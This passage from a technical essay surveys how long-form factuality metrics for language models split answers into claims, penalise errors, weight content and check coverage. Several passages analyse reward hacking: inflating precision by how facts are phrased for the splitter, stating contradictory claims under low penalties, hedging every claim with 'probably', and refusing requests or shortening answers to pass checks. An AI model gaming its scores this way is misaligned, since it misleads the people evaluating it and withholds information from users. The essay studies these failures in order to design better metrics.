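Both lists contain everything in the sentence and nothing else, so we couldn't choose between them by checking for completeness. *DecMetrics* (2025) does this check by testing whether the claims together cover the original.

Splitting can also change the score of a whole answer. Answer A has 32 true claims out of 40. If the splitter cut each true claim in two and left the false ones whole, precision would rise from 0.80 to 64/72, or 0.89. If it cut only the false ones, precision would fall to 32/48, or 0.67. Cutting every claim in two would leave precision at 0.80, because the numbers of true and false claims would both double. But F1@64, which also compares the number of true claims with a target of 64, would rise from 0.615 to 0.889, because Answer A would now have 64 true claims instead of 32.

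A model trained on such a score could raise its score by putting the facts it is sure of in phrases that the splitter divides into several claims, and packing the doubtful ones into phrases that the splitter counts as a single claim. This would increase the answer's measured precision without giving the reader any more information.

### Seven ways to split the same biographies

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested how much the splitting method matters. They took the 6,000 biographies that twelve models had written for FActScore's tests, split each one in seven ways, and ran the same checker on all the resulting claims.

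| Way of splitting | Claims per biography | Average FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims | 20.2 | 33.0% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis of the sentence | 28.1 | 33.8% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| FActScore's examples with a different instruction | 32.9 | 34.9% |
| PredPatt, which splits by grammar | 33.2 | 24.1% |
| FActScore's prompt with fewer examples | 33.9 | 35.3% |
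| Prompt with the researchers' own, finer examples | 43.5 | 33.0% |

The coarsest and finest methods gave the same average score, although the finest produced more than twice as many claims. We would expect this if the finer method split true and false statements to about the same degree. A score with a target number of claims, such as F1@32, would have varied more. Applying its formula to these averages gives roughly 0.26 for the coarsest split and 0.38 for the finest, on identical texts.

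PredPatt's low score comes more from mistakes than from how finely it splits. A language model turned PredPatt's output into sentences, but 14% of the resulting claims had no support in the original text. One was "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's two degrees. The checker then counted the splitter's errors as errors in the biography. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that its source sentence doesn't support.

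The worked examples in the prompts seem to have mattered more than the wording of the instruction. FActScore's examples build claims up piece by piece, and the model copied this, repeating earlier information in later claims. If the repeated part is false, every claim that repeats it is false too, much as joining the falsehood *f* to a truth gave Popper's theory another false consequence.

The researchers modelled their examples on Bertrand Russell's idea of atomic facts, each of which gives one thing a property or relates two things. Yet their method separated "suspenseful" films from "thrilling" ones but didn't divide Hitchcock's date of death into day, month and year. They judge a method partly by how many claims it produces that the source sentence supports, and theirs produced the most, at 42.3 per biography. But a splitter could raise that number by rewording the same claim, so the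 count alone isn't a reliable measure of quality.

### Pronouns and missing context

Splitting can also remove the information a checker needs. In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) describe a checker that rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the claim once "Susan Sarandon" replaced "she". The checker also accepted "She wrote for the school's newspaper" but rejected the version that named the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones and Wesleyan University.

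A claim that names its subject may still be ambiguous. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, discuss a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A checker given only the name "Ann Jansson" may find support for the claim in a page about someone else with that name. Gunjal and Durrett therefore want each claim to include only enough detail to identify its subject.

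Adding too much detail to a true claim makes it easier to reject. "The album was released in 2018" might become "The *Blackpink in Your Area* compilation album was released in 2018", which the checker will reject if its source doesn't mention that the album is a compilation. Gunjal and Durrett tested this with artificial evidence that left out one such detail. With a simple rewriting prompt, 13.4% of all claims changed from supported to unsupported, compared with 3.9% for SAFE's stricter prompt. They read these claims and judged that the rewriting had added too much in 72.5% of them for the simple prompt and 43.8% for SAFE's, or roughly 10% and 2% of all claims. Ordinary evidence would probably cause fewer errors, since they built theirs to expose the problem.

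The way a checker restores context can change scores far more than the choice of splitting prompt. Wanner and colleagues tried several procedures on the biographies from FActScore's tests:

| Procedure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Split only | 33.0% |
| Split, then add context to each claim | 46.0% |
| Add context to each sentence, then split | 44.6% |
| Split only, but show the checker the original sentence | 41.5% |
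| Add context, then split, and show the checker the expanded sentence | 61.5% |

Some of the increase is a correction. Adding context to the claims turned about 16% of all verdicts from false to true and only about 3% from true to false. Nearly half of the changes to true involved replacing a pronoun. But adding context before splitting also repeats safe facts. If every sentence about Quentin Tarantino first identifies him as an American filmmaker, the splitter can extract that fact repeatedly. Filtering with CORE, which removes overlapping claims, lowered the 44.6% to 40.9%, although several versions of "Dr. Dre was a rapper" still got through in another biography. The experiment cannot show which procedure is most accurate, because it compares their scores with one another and not with human verdicts.

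### VeriScore and claims that nobody can check

SAFE extracts claims from everything in an answer, including opinions and jokes. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, defined as descriptions of a single event or state with the times, places and other modifiers needed to identify it. The extracting model takes one sentence at a time and skips advice, fiction and opinion. It is also given up to three sentences before and one after, so it can replace pronouns with what they refer to. A claim then counts as supported only if the search results support every part of it.

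Three annotators compared the claims VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgements. The test somewhat favoured VeriScore, because the annotators were choosing the list with the most verifiable content and the least of anything else, and because, to save money, the researchers left out SAFE's step for removing irrelevant claims. The annotators' examples are still persuasive. From one remark about Napoleon's house on St Helena, SAFE extracted "Longwood House is a place", "a Napoleonic Museum", "one of the best Napoleonic Museums" and "one of the best Napoleonic Museums in the world".

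SAFE had also extracted "*All My Sons* has key themes". A splitter that skips such remarks gives a vague answer less credit. A claim too general to identify its subject may also fail at the next step. One such claim mentioned "a systematic review" without identifying it. Answer B would probably lose some of its claims this way, but "Marsh was born in England" would still count because it is easy to check.

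Splitting a statement into smaller claims can remove the connection between them. One answer claimed that a championship victory in 1968 "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that one strengthened the other. VeriScore keeps such claims whole, but then they are hard to verify. When people checked 320 of its claims against search results, they found support for 55% and contradictions for only 3%. The results were inconclusive for the rest, which VeriScore counts as unsupported. An answer that explains causes is therefore likely to score worse than one that lists dates, even if both are accurate.

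### Whether a detail earns credit

VeriScore's longer claims also affect whether a model benefits from being specific. Suppose a model is certain of France's population and 90% sure which year the figure is from. If it includes the year, VeriScore counts a single claim with a 90% chance of being true. Leaving out the year raises expected precision, because the claim is then certain to be true and still counts as one, provided it remains checkable. If the year counted as a separate claim, the usual cutoff would apply, and including it would raise expected precision in any answer whose precision was below 0.90.

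*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) counts details separately but keeps them attached to the claim they modify. Its example is a sentence placing France in Europe, followed by "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments". VeriScore extracts two claims from this, so a wrong year would reduce precision to 1/2. TriQua extracts a core statement from each sentence and two qualifiers from the second, which makes four units, and a wrong year would make only one of them wrong. The checker is given the qualifiers together with the core statement, so the context is kept.

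Attaching context creates duplicates in TriQua too. A sentence stating that Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two trophies there becomes two facts, each with the qualifier "played for Corinthians". TriQua counts the repeated qualifier once, so the sentence yields three units (two facts and one qualifier) instead of four.

Liu and colleagues scored 157 ChatGPT biographies with TriQua and VeriScore and compared the results with scores based on human verdicts. Across five language models used for splitting and checking, TriQua's average error was 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points per biography, while VeriScore's was 8.7 to 9.0. Treating each core statement and its qualifiers as one claim raised TriQua's error to between 9.2 and 10.1 points. This is some evidence for counting details separately. However, the human scores come from FActScore's list of atomic facts, which gives an advantage to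 methods that split text in a similar way, and any human score would depend on some way of splitting.

On a collection of short claims with the evidence already supplied, checking each claim whole achieved the highest F1, at 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for TriQua and 83.6% for VeriScore. (F1 here measures how well the verdicts match the correct labels and involves no target *K*.) Splitting gives the checker more chances to make a mistake, and one wrongly rejected part is enough to reject the whole claim. Long answers still need splitting if the score is to give partial credit.

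### Which differences survive a change of method

If we leave out the error-prone PredPatt, only three pairs of the twelve models in the seven-way experiment changed places when the splitter changed. Of these pairs, Alpaca 65B and InstructGPT were the furthest apart with FActScore's prompt, where Alpaca led by 46.9% to 43.6%. With the coarsest prompt, Alpaca trailed by 42.8% to 43.2%. Any two models more than 3.3 points apart with FActScore's prompt stayed in the same order with the other five splitters.

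Even the reversal between Alpaca and InstructGPT may be due more to length than to splitting. The scores seem to include FActScore's penalty for answers with fewer than ten claims, and the coarsest method found only 10.9 claims in an average Alpaca biography. Much larger gaps can reverse when PredPatt is among the splitting methods compared. GPT-4 led Alpaca 65B by nine points under FActScore's prompt but trailed it by about one under PredPatt.

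A gap of four or five points between two models is therefore fairly reliable if the same competent splitter handled both and the test included hundreds of answers. It means little if the scores come from different procedures, because restoring context moved the average for the same biographies by as much as 28.5 points, more than the 20.7 that separated GPT-4 from Vicuna 7B. It also means little for a single pair of biographies, because the best methods' scores differ from human scores by about eight points per biography.

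Rankings can also depend on the task. Song and colleagues used VeriScore to compare 16 models on six kinds of request, with the median number of claims as the target. GPT-4o came first on five of them, but on ordinary ChatGPT conversations a small Mistral model beat it, 54.8 to 51.5. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 12.5 points less than another, and Song and colleagues attribute this to its answers having about half as many sentences.

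All these models date from 2024 or earlier. For models that make few errors, a small change in precision can be a proportionally large change in the error rate. If an answer has 19 true claims and one false one, 5% of its claims are wrong. A splitter that cut each true claim in two would reduce that to 2.6%, and readers of a published comparison would think the model made about half as many mistakes.

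## Paying for content and charging for error

Splitting affects precision and F1@K so much because both scores count every claim equally, however little information it contains. A score could instead add *w* points for each true claim, where *w* measures the claim's content, subtract λ points for each false one, and give zero for a claim left out. Like Levi's formula and Dorst and Mandelkern's, this balances probability against content, but λ can also be large enough that a harmful error scores worse than saying nothing.

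### When a claim is worth making

If a claim has a probability *p* of being true, its expected payment is

*p* · *w* − (1 − *p*) · λ

Silence earns 0, so the claim is worth making when

*p* > λ/(*w* + λ)

With λ at 0.1, a claim with a content of 0.30 is worth making if it has more than a 25% chance of being true, while a vague claim with a content of 0.02 needs more than an 83% chance. Unlike the cutoffs for precision and F1@K, this cutoff doesn't depend on the rest of the answer, so dropping a weak claim no longer makes the next weakest one worth dropping, and a model with few true claims has no extra reason to guess. Padding such as "Marsh was a person" adds nothing to the score because it has no content.

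Answer A's 32 true claims earn 32 × 0.30 = 9.6, if they have the same average content as the false ones. Its eight errors subtract 0.8, leaving 8.8. The table shows the effect of raising the charge.

| Charge per error, λ | Cutoff for content 0.30 | Cutoff for content 0.02 | Answer A (detailed) | Answer B (vague) | Answer C (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 83% | **8.8** | 0.68 | 1.0 |
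| 0.3 | 50% | 94% | **7.2** | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 75% | 98% | **2.4** | −0.12 | 1.0 |
| 2.7 | 90% | 99% | −12.0 | −1.92 | **1.0** |

Answer B never scores highest, and Answer C, the minimal biography, scores higher than Answer A only when the penalty for an error exceeds about 1.1. That is more than three times the average credit for a true claim in Answer A, so Answer C is the better choice only for a reader who would give up more than three such facts to avoid one mistake.

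A low charge can reward a model for contradicting itself. Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to Marsh having been born in London and 40% to Leeds, and each claim has a content of 0.39. With a charge λ of 0.1, the cutoff is 20%, so the model raises its expected score by stating both as facts in different parts of the biography. If the charge is at least as large as the content, the cutoff is at least 50%, and two incompatible claims can't both be above it.

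### Measuring content

The philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed two measures of content in 1952. Wheeler and Natarajan (2022), in *Engineering Semantic Communication*, explain that both rest on logical probability instead of observed frequencies. In the simplest case, the logical probability of a statement is the share of all possible situations in which it would be true. The first measure, cont, is 1 minus that share. The second is

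inf = log₂(1/(1 − cont))

If we give Latif's four law schools equal weight, "Yale" has a cont of 0.75 and an inf of 2 bits, while "Yale or Harvard" has a cont of 0.5 and an inf of 1 bit. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula uses cont, and Skipper's uses inf with a different logarithm base.

A contradiction has the most content on both measures, because it rules out every situation. Its cont is 1 and its inf is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result because a contradiction asserts too much to be true. The result causes no problem here because the score rewards only true claims, so a contradiction always incurs the penalty λ.

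Nobody can list all the possible lives that Helen Marsh might have led, so a score for biographies needs something easier to count. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv offer one in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*. They remove the subject's name from a claim and count how many entities of the same type fit what remains:

*I* = 1 − log(matching entities)/log(all entities)

An AI agent gets the counts by querying Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. It counted 12,352,844 people, including 20,313 born in London and 135,340 born in England. "Born in London" therefore has a content of 0.39, and "born in England" has a content of 0.28. "Marsh was a person" applies to everyone, so its content is 0.

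This is surprise on a different scale. If *P* is the share of all entities that match, the formula becomes

*I* = −log *P*/log(all entities)

CORE weights claims by the same kind of quantity as the numerator. The denominator is the same for every claim about a person, and is 16.3 with natural logarithms. About 0.16% of the people in Wikidata were born in London, so the claim that someone was born there has a surprise of 6.4, and the ratio is 6.4/16.3, or 0.39.

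Measuring surprise also makes the reward less sensitive to how a sentence is split into claims. The surprise of two independent facts together is the sum of their separate surprises, so splitting a true sentence into independent parts doesn't change its reward. But if the splitter cuts a false sentence into three false claims, a fixed penalty λ applies three times. A penalty proportional to each claim's content would avoid this.

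A scoring rule also has to handle claims that overlap. "Born in London" and "born in England" would together earn 0.67, although the second adds nothing to the first. Goren and colleagues remove duplicates before adding up the content of a text, but a score would also need a rule like CORE's for claims that follow from others.

The denominator is a problem when answers cover different subjects. A true claim that fits half of all people scores 0.04, while one that fits half of the eight planets scores 0.33. The same λ would therefore make a model much more cautious about people than about planets.

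### London or England

Suppose a model is 60% sure that Marsh was born in London and 90% sure that she was born in England, but it can state only one of these claims.

| Claim | Content | Confidence | Expected payment, λ = 0 | Expected payment, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in London | 0.39 | 0.6 | 0.234 | 0.154 |
| Born in England | 0.28 | 0.9 | **0.252** | **0.232** |

Either claim is better than silence, but "England" is the better of the two, even without a penalty. In general, the more specific claim wins when

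P(London)/P(England) > (0.28 + λ)/(0.39 + λ)

The left side is the chance that Marsh was born in London if she was born in England, which is 0.67 here. The right side is 0.72 without a penalty and 0.81 with λ at 0.2, and it approaches 1 as the penalty grows. If the model remains 90% sure of England, "London" becomes the better claim once the model's confidence in London passes about 0.65 without a penalty, or about 0.73 with λ at 0.2.

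A model that is only 60% sure of "London" is therefore right to answer "England" instead. If it were 80% sure, the same answer would be evasive and, with λ at 0.2, would lower the expected reward from 0.272 to 0.232. "England" scores higher on precision in both cases.

This result depends on the logarithm. If we measured content by the share of people ruled out, as Dorst and Mandelkern's formula does, the model would almost always choose "England".

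### What an error should cost

Most tests of language models don't penalize errors. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* that this rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers this way. Measuring accuracy only on the questions a model attempts instead encourages it to decline to answer, as *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) points out.

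Kalai and colleagues proposed writing a confidence threshold *t* into each question. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75, and 9 at 0.9. This is the rule above with *w* set to 1, because λ/(1 + λ) then equals *t*.

There are two ways to extend the idea to claims with different amounts of content. Penalizing a false claim by *w* · *t*/(1 − *t*), where *w* is the reward it would have earned if true, gives every claim the same confidence cutoff, *t*. A fixed penalty instead lets the model make specific claims when it is less sure of them, since they earn more when true. That seems reasonable for birthplaces but not for doses of medicine.

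In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how the marking scheme affects the scores of a simple method for reducing errors. Four models answered 4,326 factual questions, first normally and then with a consistency check, in which a model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. Each cell in the table below gives the score without the check and then with it.

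| Model | Accuracy, no marking rule stated | Score when the question states a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, while one who penalized errors would adopt it. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

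The right penalty depends on what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of an elevator. In 2025 they called penalties based on real harm impractical, because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. A test can avoid this difficulty by stating a threshold, since even an arbitrary value shows whether a model can adjust. This doesn't help much in ordinary use because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledged in 2026, people rarely state a threshold, so someone still has to choose λ for them.

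A developer who trains a model with a single penalty for errors chooses that penalty for every user. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) gives two examples. The training method TruthRL sets the penalty at 1, so answering is the better choice whenever the model is more than 50% sure, while Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) instead lets users set a required level of accuracy for each request, and trains the model to be as informative as that level allows. Users may find this easier to understand than a penalty for errors, but the model isn't guaranteed to reach the required level. At the strictest setting, only 23.6% of the outputs contained nothing but verified facts.

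### Whether models follow a stated penalty

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) questions whether a model that abstains more is responding to the stakes. The main experiment used four small open models, each at three stages of training. With the threshold at 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold, the opposite of what the rule requires.

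Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly. Eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also barely changed how often they abstained. These models are much weaker than the four that Kalai and colleagues tested, which did respond to the threshold, so the result may not apply to the best systems. But it shows that a high rate of abstention can come from the wording of a prompt.

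A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon used each model's own judgement to estimate the probability that its answer was correct, and kept the answer only if that probability exceeded *t*. At a threshold of 0.5, this answered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. It did better than the prompt with the added line, under which the models answered only 7%. But the cutoff λ/(*w* + λ) is only as good as the estimate of *p* compared with it. When Moon calibrated the estimates on one set of questions and applied that calibration to another, the results could be worse than never answering.

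### From short answers to long ones

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues counted a long answer as an error if it contained even one falsehood, though they thought it would be natural to consider degrees of error. Taken literally, this rule means that with a threshold of 0.75, a biography with forty claims is worth giving only if there is a 75% chance that all forty are true. If the errors are independent, the model needs to be about 99.3% sure of each claim.

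Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with a similar all-or-nothing reward. An answer earned 1 point if a checker supported every claim and 0 otherwise, with small deductions for bad formatting and thin content. After training, 44% of the biographies written by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, passed this test, up from 5%. But the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 5.2, and the number of supported claims fell from about 4.8 to 2.7. The model also learned to refuse about 30% of requests, and the test counts refusals as fully correct. Another version, in which the checker also graded a summary of the model's reasoning, averaged 8.0 claims, about 6.1 of them supported, so the reward doesn't always reduce the number of supported claims.

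Charging for each false claim separately is less drastic. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, used the reward

sum of (*z* − ε) over all the claims in an answer

where *z* is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A true claim earns 1 − ε and a false one costs ε, so a claim is worth making when its probability exceeds ε. Their best balance between accuracy and recall came with ε at 0.6. At 1.0 a true claim earns nothing, and the model became too cautious.

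This reward has no term for content. With ε at 0.6, Answer A would score 8.0, Answer C 2.0 and the vague Answer B 15.0. Liu and Wang also require claims to be relevant and verifiable, which might disqualify some of Answer B's claims. But "born in England" would pass both tests, and under this reward it is always at least as good a choice as "born in London". Penalizing errors discourages careless guessing, but the reward would also need a term for content to discourage vagueness.

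### Scoring "probably"

A model that assigns 60% probability to London can also write "Marsh was probably born in London". If a checker ignores the hedge, this sentence gets the same reward or penalty as the unhedged claim, so the model scores no better for expressing its uncertainty honestly.

A checker can instead treat the hedge as part of the claim. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) does this in its grading instructions, so an exception doesn't count against a claim containing "often". This works for generalisations, but "Marsh was probably born in London" could be defended as a fair reading of the records even if Marsh was born in Leeds. A model could therefore put "probably" in front of every claim and almost never be penalised for an error.

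A better approach is to treat the hedge as a forecast and score its accuracy. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses several language models to convert a hedged sentence into a confidence score from 0 to 100, based only on its wording. *MetaFaith* (2025) also rates how assertive a sentence is, but its instructions rank "likely" as more assertive than "probable", a distinction many readers wouldn't make. Asking the model for a number avoids this conversion, and *LoVeC* (2025) trains a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence of a long answer. But a sentence may contain several claims, and numbers can read strangely, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

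Once the model has stated a confidence *q*, a proper scoring rule can make honesty the best policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reward of this kind by Damani and colleagues:

*z* − (*q* − *z*)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. At full confidence, a right answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one receives −1. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, where it is *p*².

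The choice of penalty matters because some penalties can make a deliberately wrong reply worth more than an honest one. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier score, an honest reply with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong reply given with zero confidence would earn 0. With the Brier score, the honest reply is worth 0.25 and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0.

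Long answers raise another difficulty. Since *p*² is never negative, adding up this reward over many claims would pay a model to list every long shot it could think of, each with an honest low confidence. A charge for each claim would prevent this. Liu and Wang tried a joint reward with such a charge, but they also added 1 to the Brier term:

sum of (*z* + 1 − (*z* − *q*)² − ε)

If ε is 0.6, a false claim stated with zero confidence earns 0.4, so even this version rewards the model for including claims it labels as false. In practice the model failed in a different way, by stating confidence above 0.9 for about 95% of its claims. Liu and Wang give two reasons. Most claims became correct as training went on, which favoured high confidence everywhere, and the reward varied far more with which claims an answer contained than with how well it stated its confidence. The model's confidence distinguished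 true claims from false ones somewhat better when it was trained separately, before factuality.

### Scoring what the reader learns

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) scores a text by what a reader can predict from it. The training method starts with a question whose answer is known and asks the model for a paragraph on its subject. A reader then uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the correct one. The model can't gain by adding a claim it knows is false and stating zero confidence in it, because the question is fixed and such a claim doesn't help the reader answer it.

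This reward accounts for truth, content and hedging together. Suppose again that the model is 60% sure of London and 90% sure of England. The reader starts with Wikidata's shares, in which 0.16% of people were born in London, 0.93% elsewhere in England and the rest in other countries. The last column shows how much the text should raise the logarithm of the reader's probability for the right place, divided by 16.3 to match the content scale.

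| What the biography states | Reader: London | Reader: rest of England | Reader: elsewhere | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, which the reader believes at 99% | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0.12 |
| London, with 60% confidence | 60% | 0.4% | 39.6% | 0.19 |
| England, which the reader believes at 99% | 15% | 84% | 1% | 0.22 |
| England with 90% confidence, London with 60% | 60% | 30% | 10% | **0.27** |

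An unhedged "England" again beats an unhedged "London". But the best text gives both places with the right confidence, such as "born in England, probably in London", so that the reader learns about London without becoming too sure of it.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with this reward. The resulting model was about as accurate as similar models trained for factuality, but its stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely. This held even for biographies, which the training had not included. The method assumes that real readers interpret hedges roughly as the reader in training does, so someone who treats "probably" as "certainly" would benefit much less.

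### Rare facts and useful facts

Rewarding surprise favors rare facts, which may not be the ones readers need. A telephone number normally belongs to one person, so stating Marsh's number would have a content of 1, the maximum, and earn more than twice the reward for "born in London". An important fact can also score low. Suppose a database lists 10,000 medicines, and 3,000 are unsafe in pregnancy. A warning about pregnancy would have a content of only 0.13, while a unique code stamped on the tablets would have a content of 1.

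Rarity can also make the less probable of two claims the better one to state. Suppose a model is 60% sure that Marsh was born in London and 35% sure that she was born in a Welsh village, the birthplace of just five people in Wikidata. The village has a content of 0.90. Without a penalty, naming the village is worth 0.315 and naming London is worth 0.234. With λ at 0.2, the values are 0.185 and 0.154, and London is the better answer only when λ exceeds about 0.32. Choosing the village violates the filtering principle, which forbids choosing an option over a more probable one. Giving every town the same content, as Dorst and Mandelkern did with Latif's law schools, would prevent this violation.

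The counts have limits too. Wikidata probably lists many people without a birthplace, which would make every birthplace look rarer than it is. Goren and colleagues also acknowledge that their formula treats all entities as equally likely. They use the counts only to estimate how much information a text retains after editing.

A measure that doesn't account for the question also rewards digressions. Amatya and colleagues found that, for every method that gave long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained true but off-topic claims. One of the training rewards they studied rose with the number of such claims. Weighting those claims by surprise could make this worse, since an obscure fact about the Thames estuary might score higher than a basic one about Marsh.

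Measuring content relative to a question, as Dorst and Mandelkern do, would avoid this, but a request for a biography doesn't contain one definite question. Band and colleagues supply their own questions. Marsh's telephone number would then add nothing to the score unless it answered one of them, but the score depends on who chooses the questions. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) objects that counting supported claims doesn't distinguish central information from peripheral information, and gives each request its own list of key points for the answer to cover.

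## Checking an answer against what it should contain

With a list of key points, what counts as content depends on the question, as it does in Dorst and Mandelkern's measure. "Born in London" earns credit because the list for a biography includes Marsh's birthplace, not because few people share it. The list also shows what an answer has left out. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the health effects of coffee. An answer that mentions only the benefits may be entirely true and still mislead, because it leaves out anxiety and poor sleep. Dejl, Barry and colleagues argue in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that omissions in sensitive fields can do as much harm as false statements.

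### Making and using the list

Wanner and colleagues trace this method to 2003, when Ellen Voorhees proposed judging answers by "nuggets", short facts labeled "vital" or "okay". Language models now do most of the judging.

In *Beyond Precision*, a program starts by retrieving documents for the question, for example from Wikipedia for a biography. A language model extracts short facts from them, and the program groups near-duplicates and keeps one fact from each group. A model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (*r*), meaning how directly it helps to answer the question, and for salience (*s*), meaning how central it is to the topic. The two ratings give its importance:

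importance = α · (*r* − 1)/4 + β · (*s* − 1)/4

The researchers choose α and β, and the highest-ranked facts form the list. A judge model then decides whether the answer states or clearly implies each fact. Coverage is the total importance of the facts the answer includes, divided by the total importance of the whole list. To calculate precision, the program checks the answer's own claims against the same documents. F1 combines coverage and precision as F1@K does, but measures coverage against the list instead of a target number of facts.

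Here is an invented list for Helen Marsh, with α and β both at one half.

| Reference fact | Importance | Answer A (detailed) | Answer B (vague) | Answer C (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh was a marine biologist | 1.00 | yes | no | yes |
| She founded a research station at Whitby | 1.00 | yes | no | no |
| She wrote her doctorate on the breeding of eels | 0.75 | yes | no | no |
| She was an assistant on a survey of the Thames estuary in 1956 | 0.50 | no | no | no |
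| She was born in London | 0.50 | yes | no | no |
| She died in 1988 | 0.25 | yes | no | yes |
| **Coverage** | | **0.88** | **0** | **0.31** |
| **Precision** | | **0.80** | **0.975** | **1.00** |
| **F1** | | **0.84** | **0** | **0.48** |

Answer B came first under F1@32, but here it scores 0, because "her work concerned living things" doesn't imply any fact on the list. Answer C loses marks for the facts it leaves out, and because "born in England" doesn't imply "born in London".

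### How much models leave out

*Beyond Precision* applied this method to six fairly small or old models. They answered 183 requests for biographies, 200 prompts from LongFact and 200 from LongForm, a collection of instructions that a language model wrote to fit existing texts. Each cell below gives, in order, precision, coverage with all facts weighted equally, and the number of claims in the answer per listed fact.

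| Model | LongForm | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7%, 5.3%, 1.8 | 35.9%, 30.3%, 4.1 | 8.0%, 5.0%, 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7%, 8.5%, 2.1 | 34.4%, 31.8%, 4.7 | 14.0%, 9.9%, 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.1%, 4.4%, 2.0 | 36.5%, 34.7%, 5.3 | 6.3%, 3.0%, 2.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.7%, 6.2%, 1.9 | 35.5%, 37.9%, 4.6 | 9.9%, 4.8%, 2.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.4%, 7.2%, 1.4 | 38.6%, 42.6%, 5.2 | 13.3%, 9.1%, 2.5 |
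| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 24.5%, 8.3%, 3.1 | 28.6%, 44.4%, 8.1 | 14.1%, 10.9%, 3.1 |

Models were much better at precision than at coverage on biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher coverage than precision. The researchers' general conclusion that models are much better at precision therefore doesn't hold for LongFact.

The precision figures are also suspiciously low. For most of the rejected claims, the judge found no support in the documents but no contradiction either. The program had probably retrieved too little to check the answers properly, and it built the lists of facts from the same documents. Its instructions also asked for specific and unusual facts. A coverage of 5% may therefore partly reflect an odd selection of facts in the list.

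The researchers compared the lengths of the answers, though they call this an analysis of input length. On LongFact, where the lists averaged 7.4 facts, Gemini wrote about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38. Gemini's coverage was less than two points higher, while its precision was ten points lower. This trade-off is hard to see elsewhere. Gemini led on both measures for biographies, and on LongForm, Llama 70B had slightly higher coverage than Gemini with a third fewer claims. Because these are different models, the comparison can't separate the effects of length and knowledge.

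The researchers also shortened each list to its one or five most important facts. Models covered those few facts fairly well but were less reliable on the full list. When the list had only one fact, choosing it by relevance alone often lowered coverage. This suggests that models tend to state the most prominent fact about a subject even if another fact answers the question more directly.

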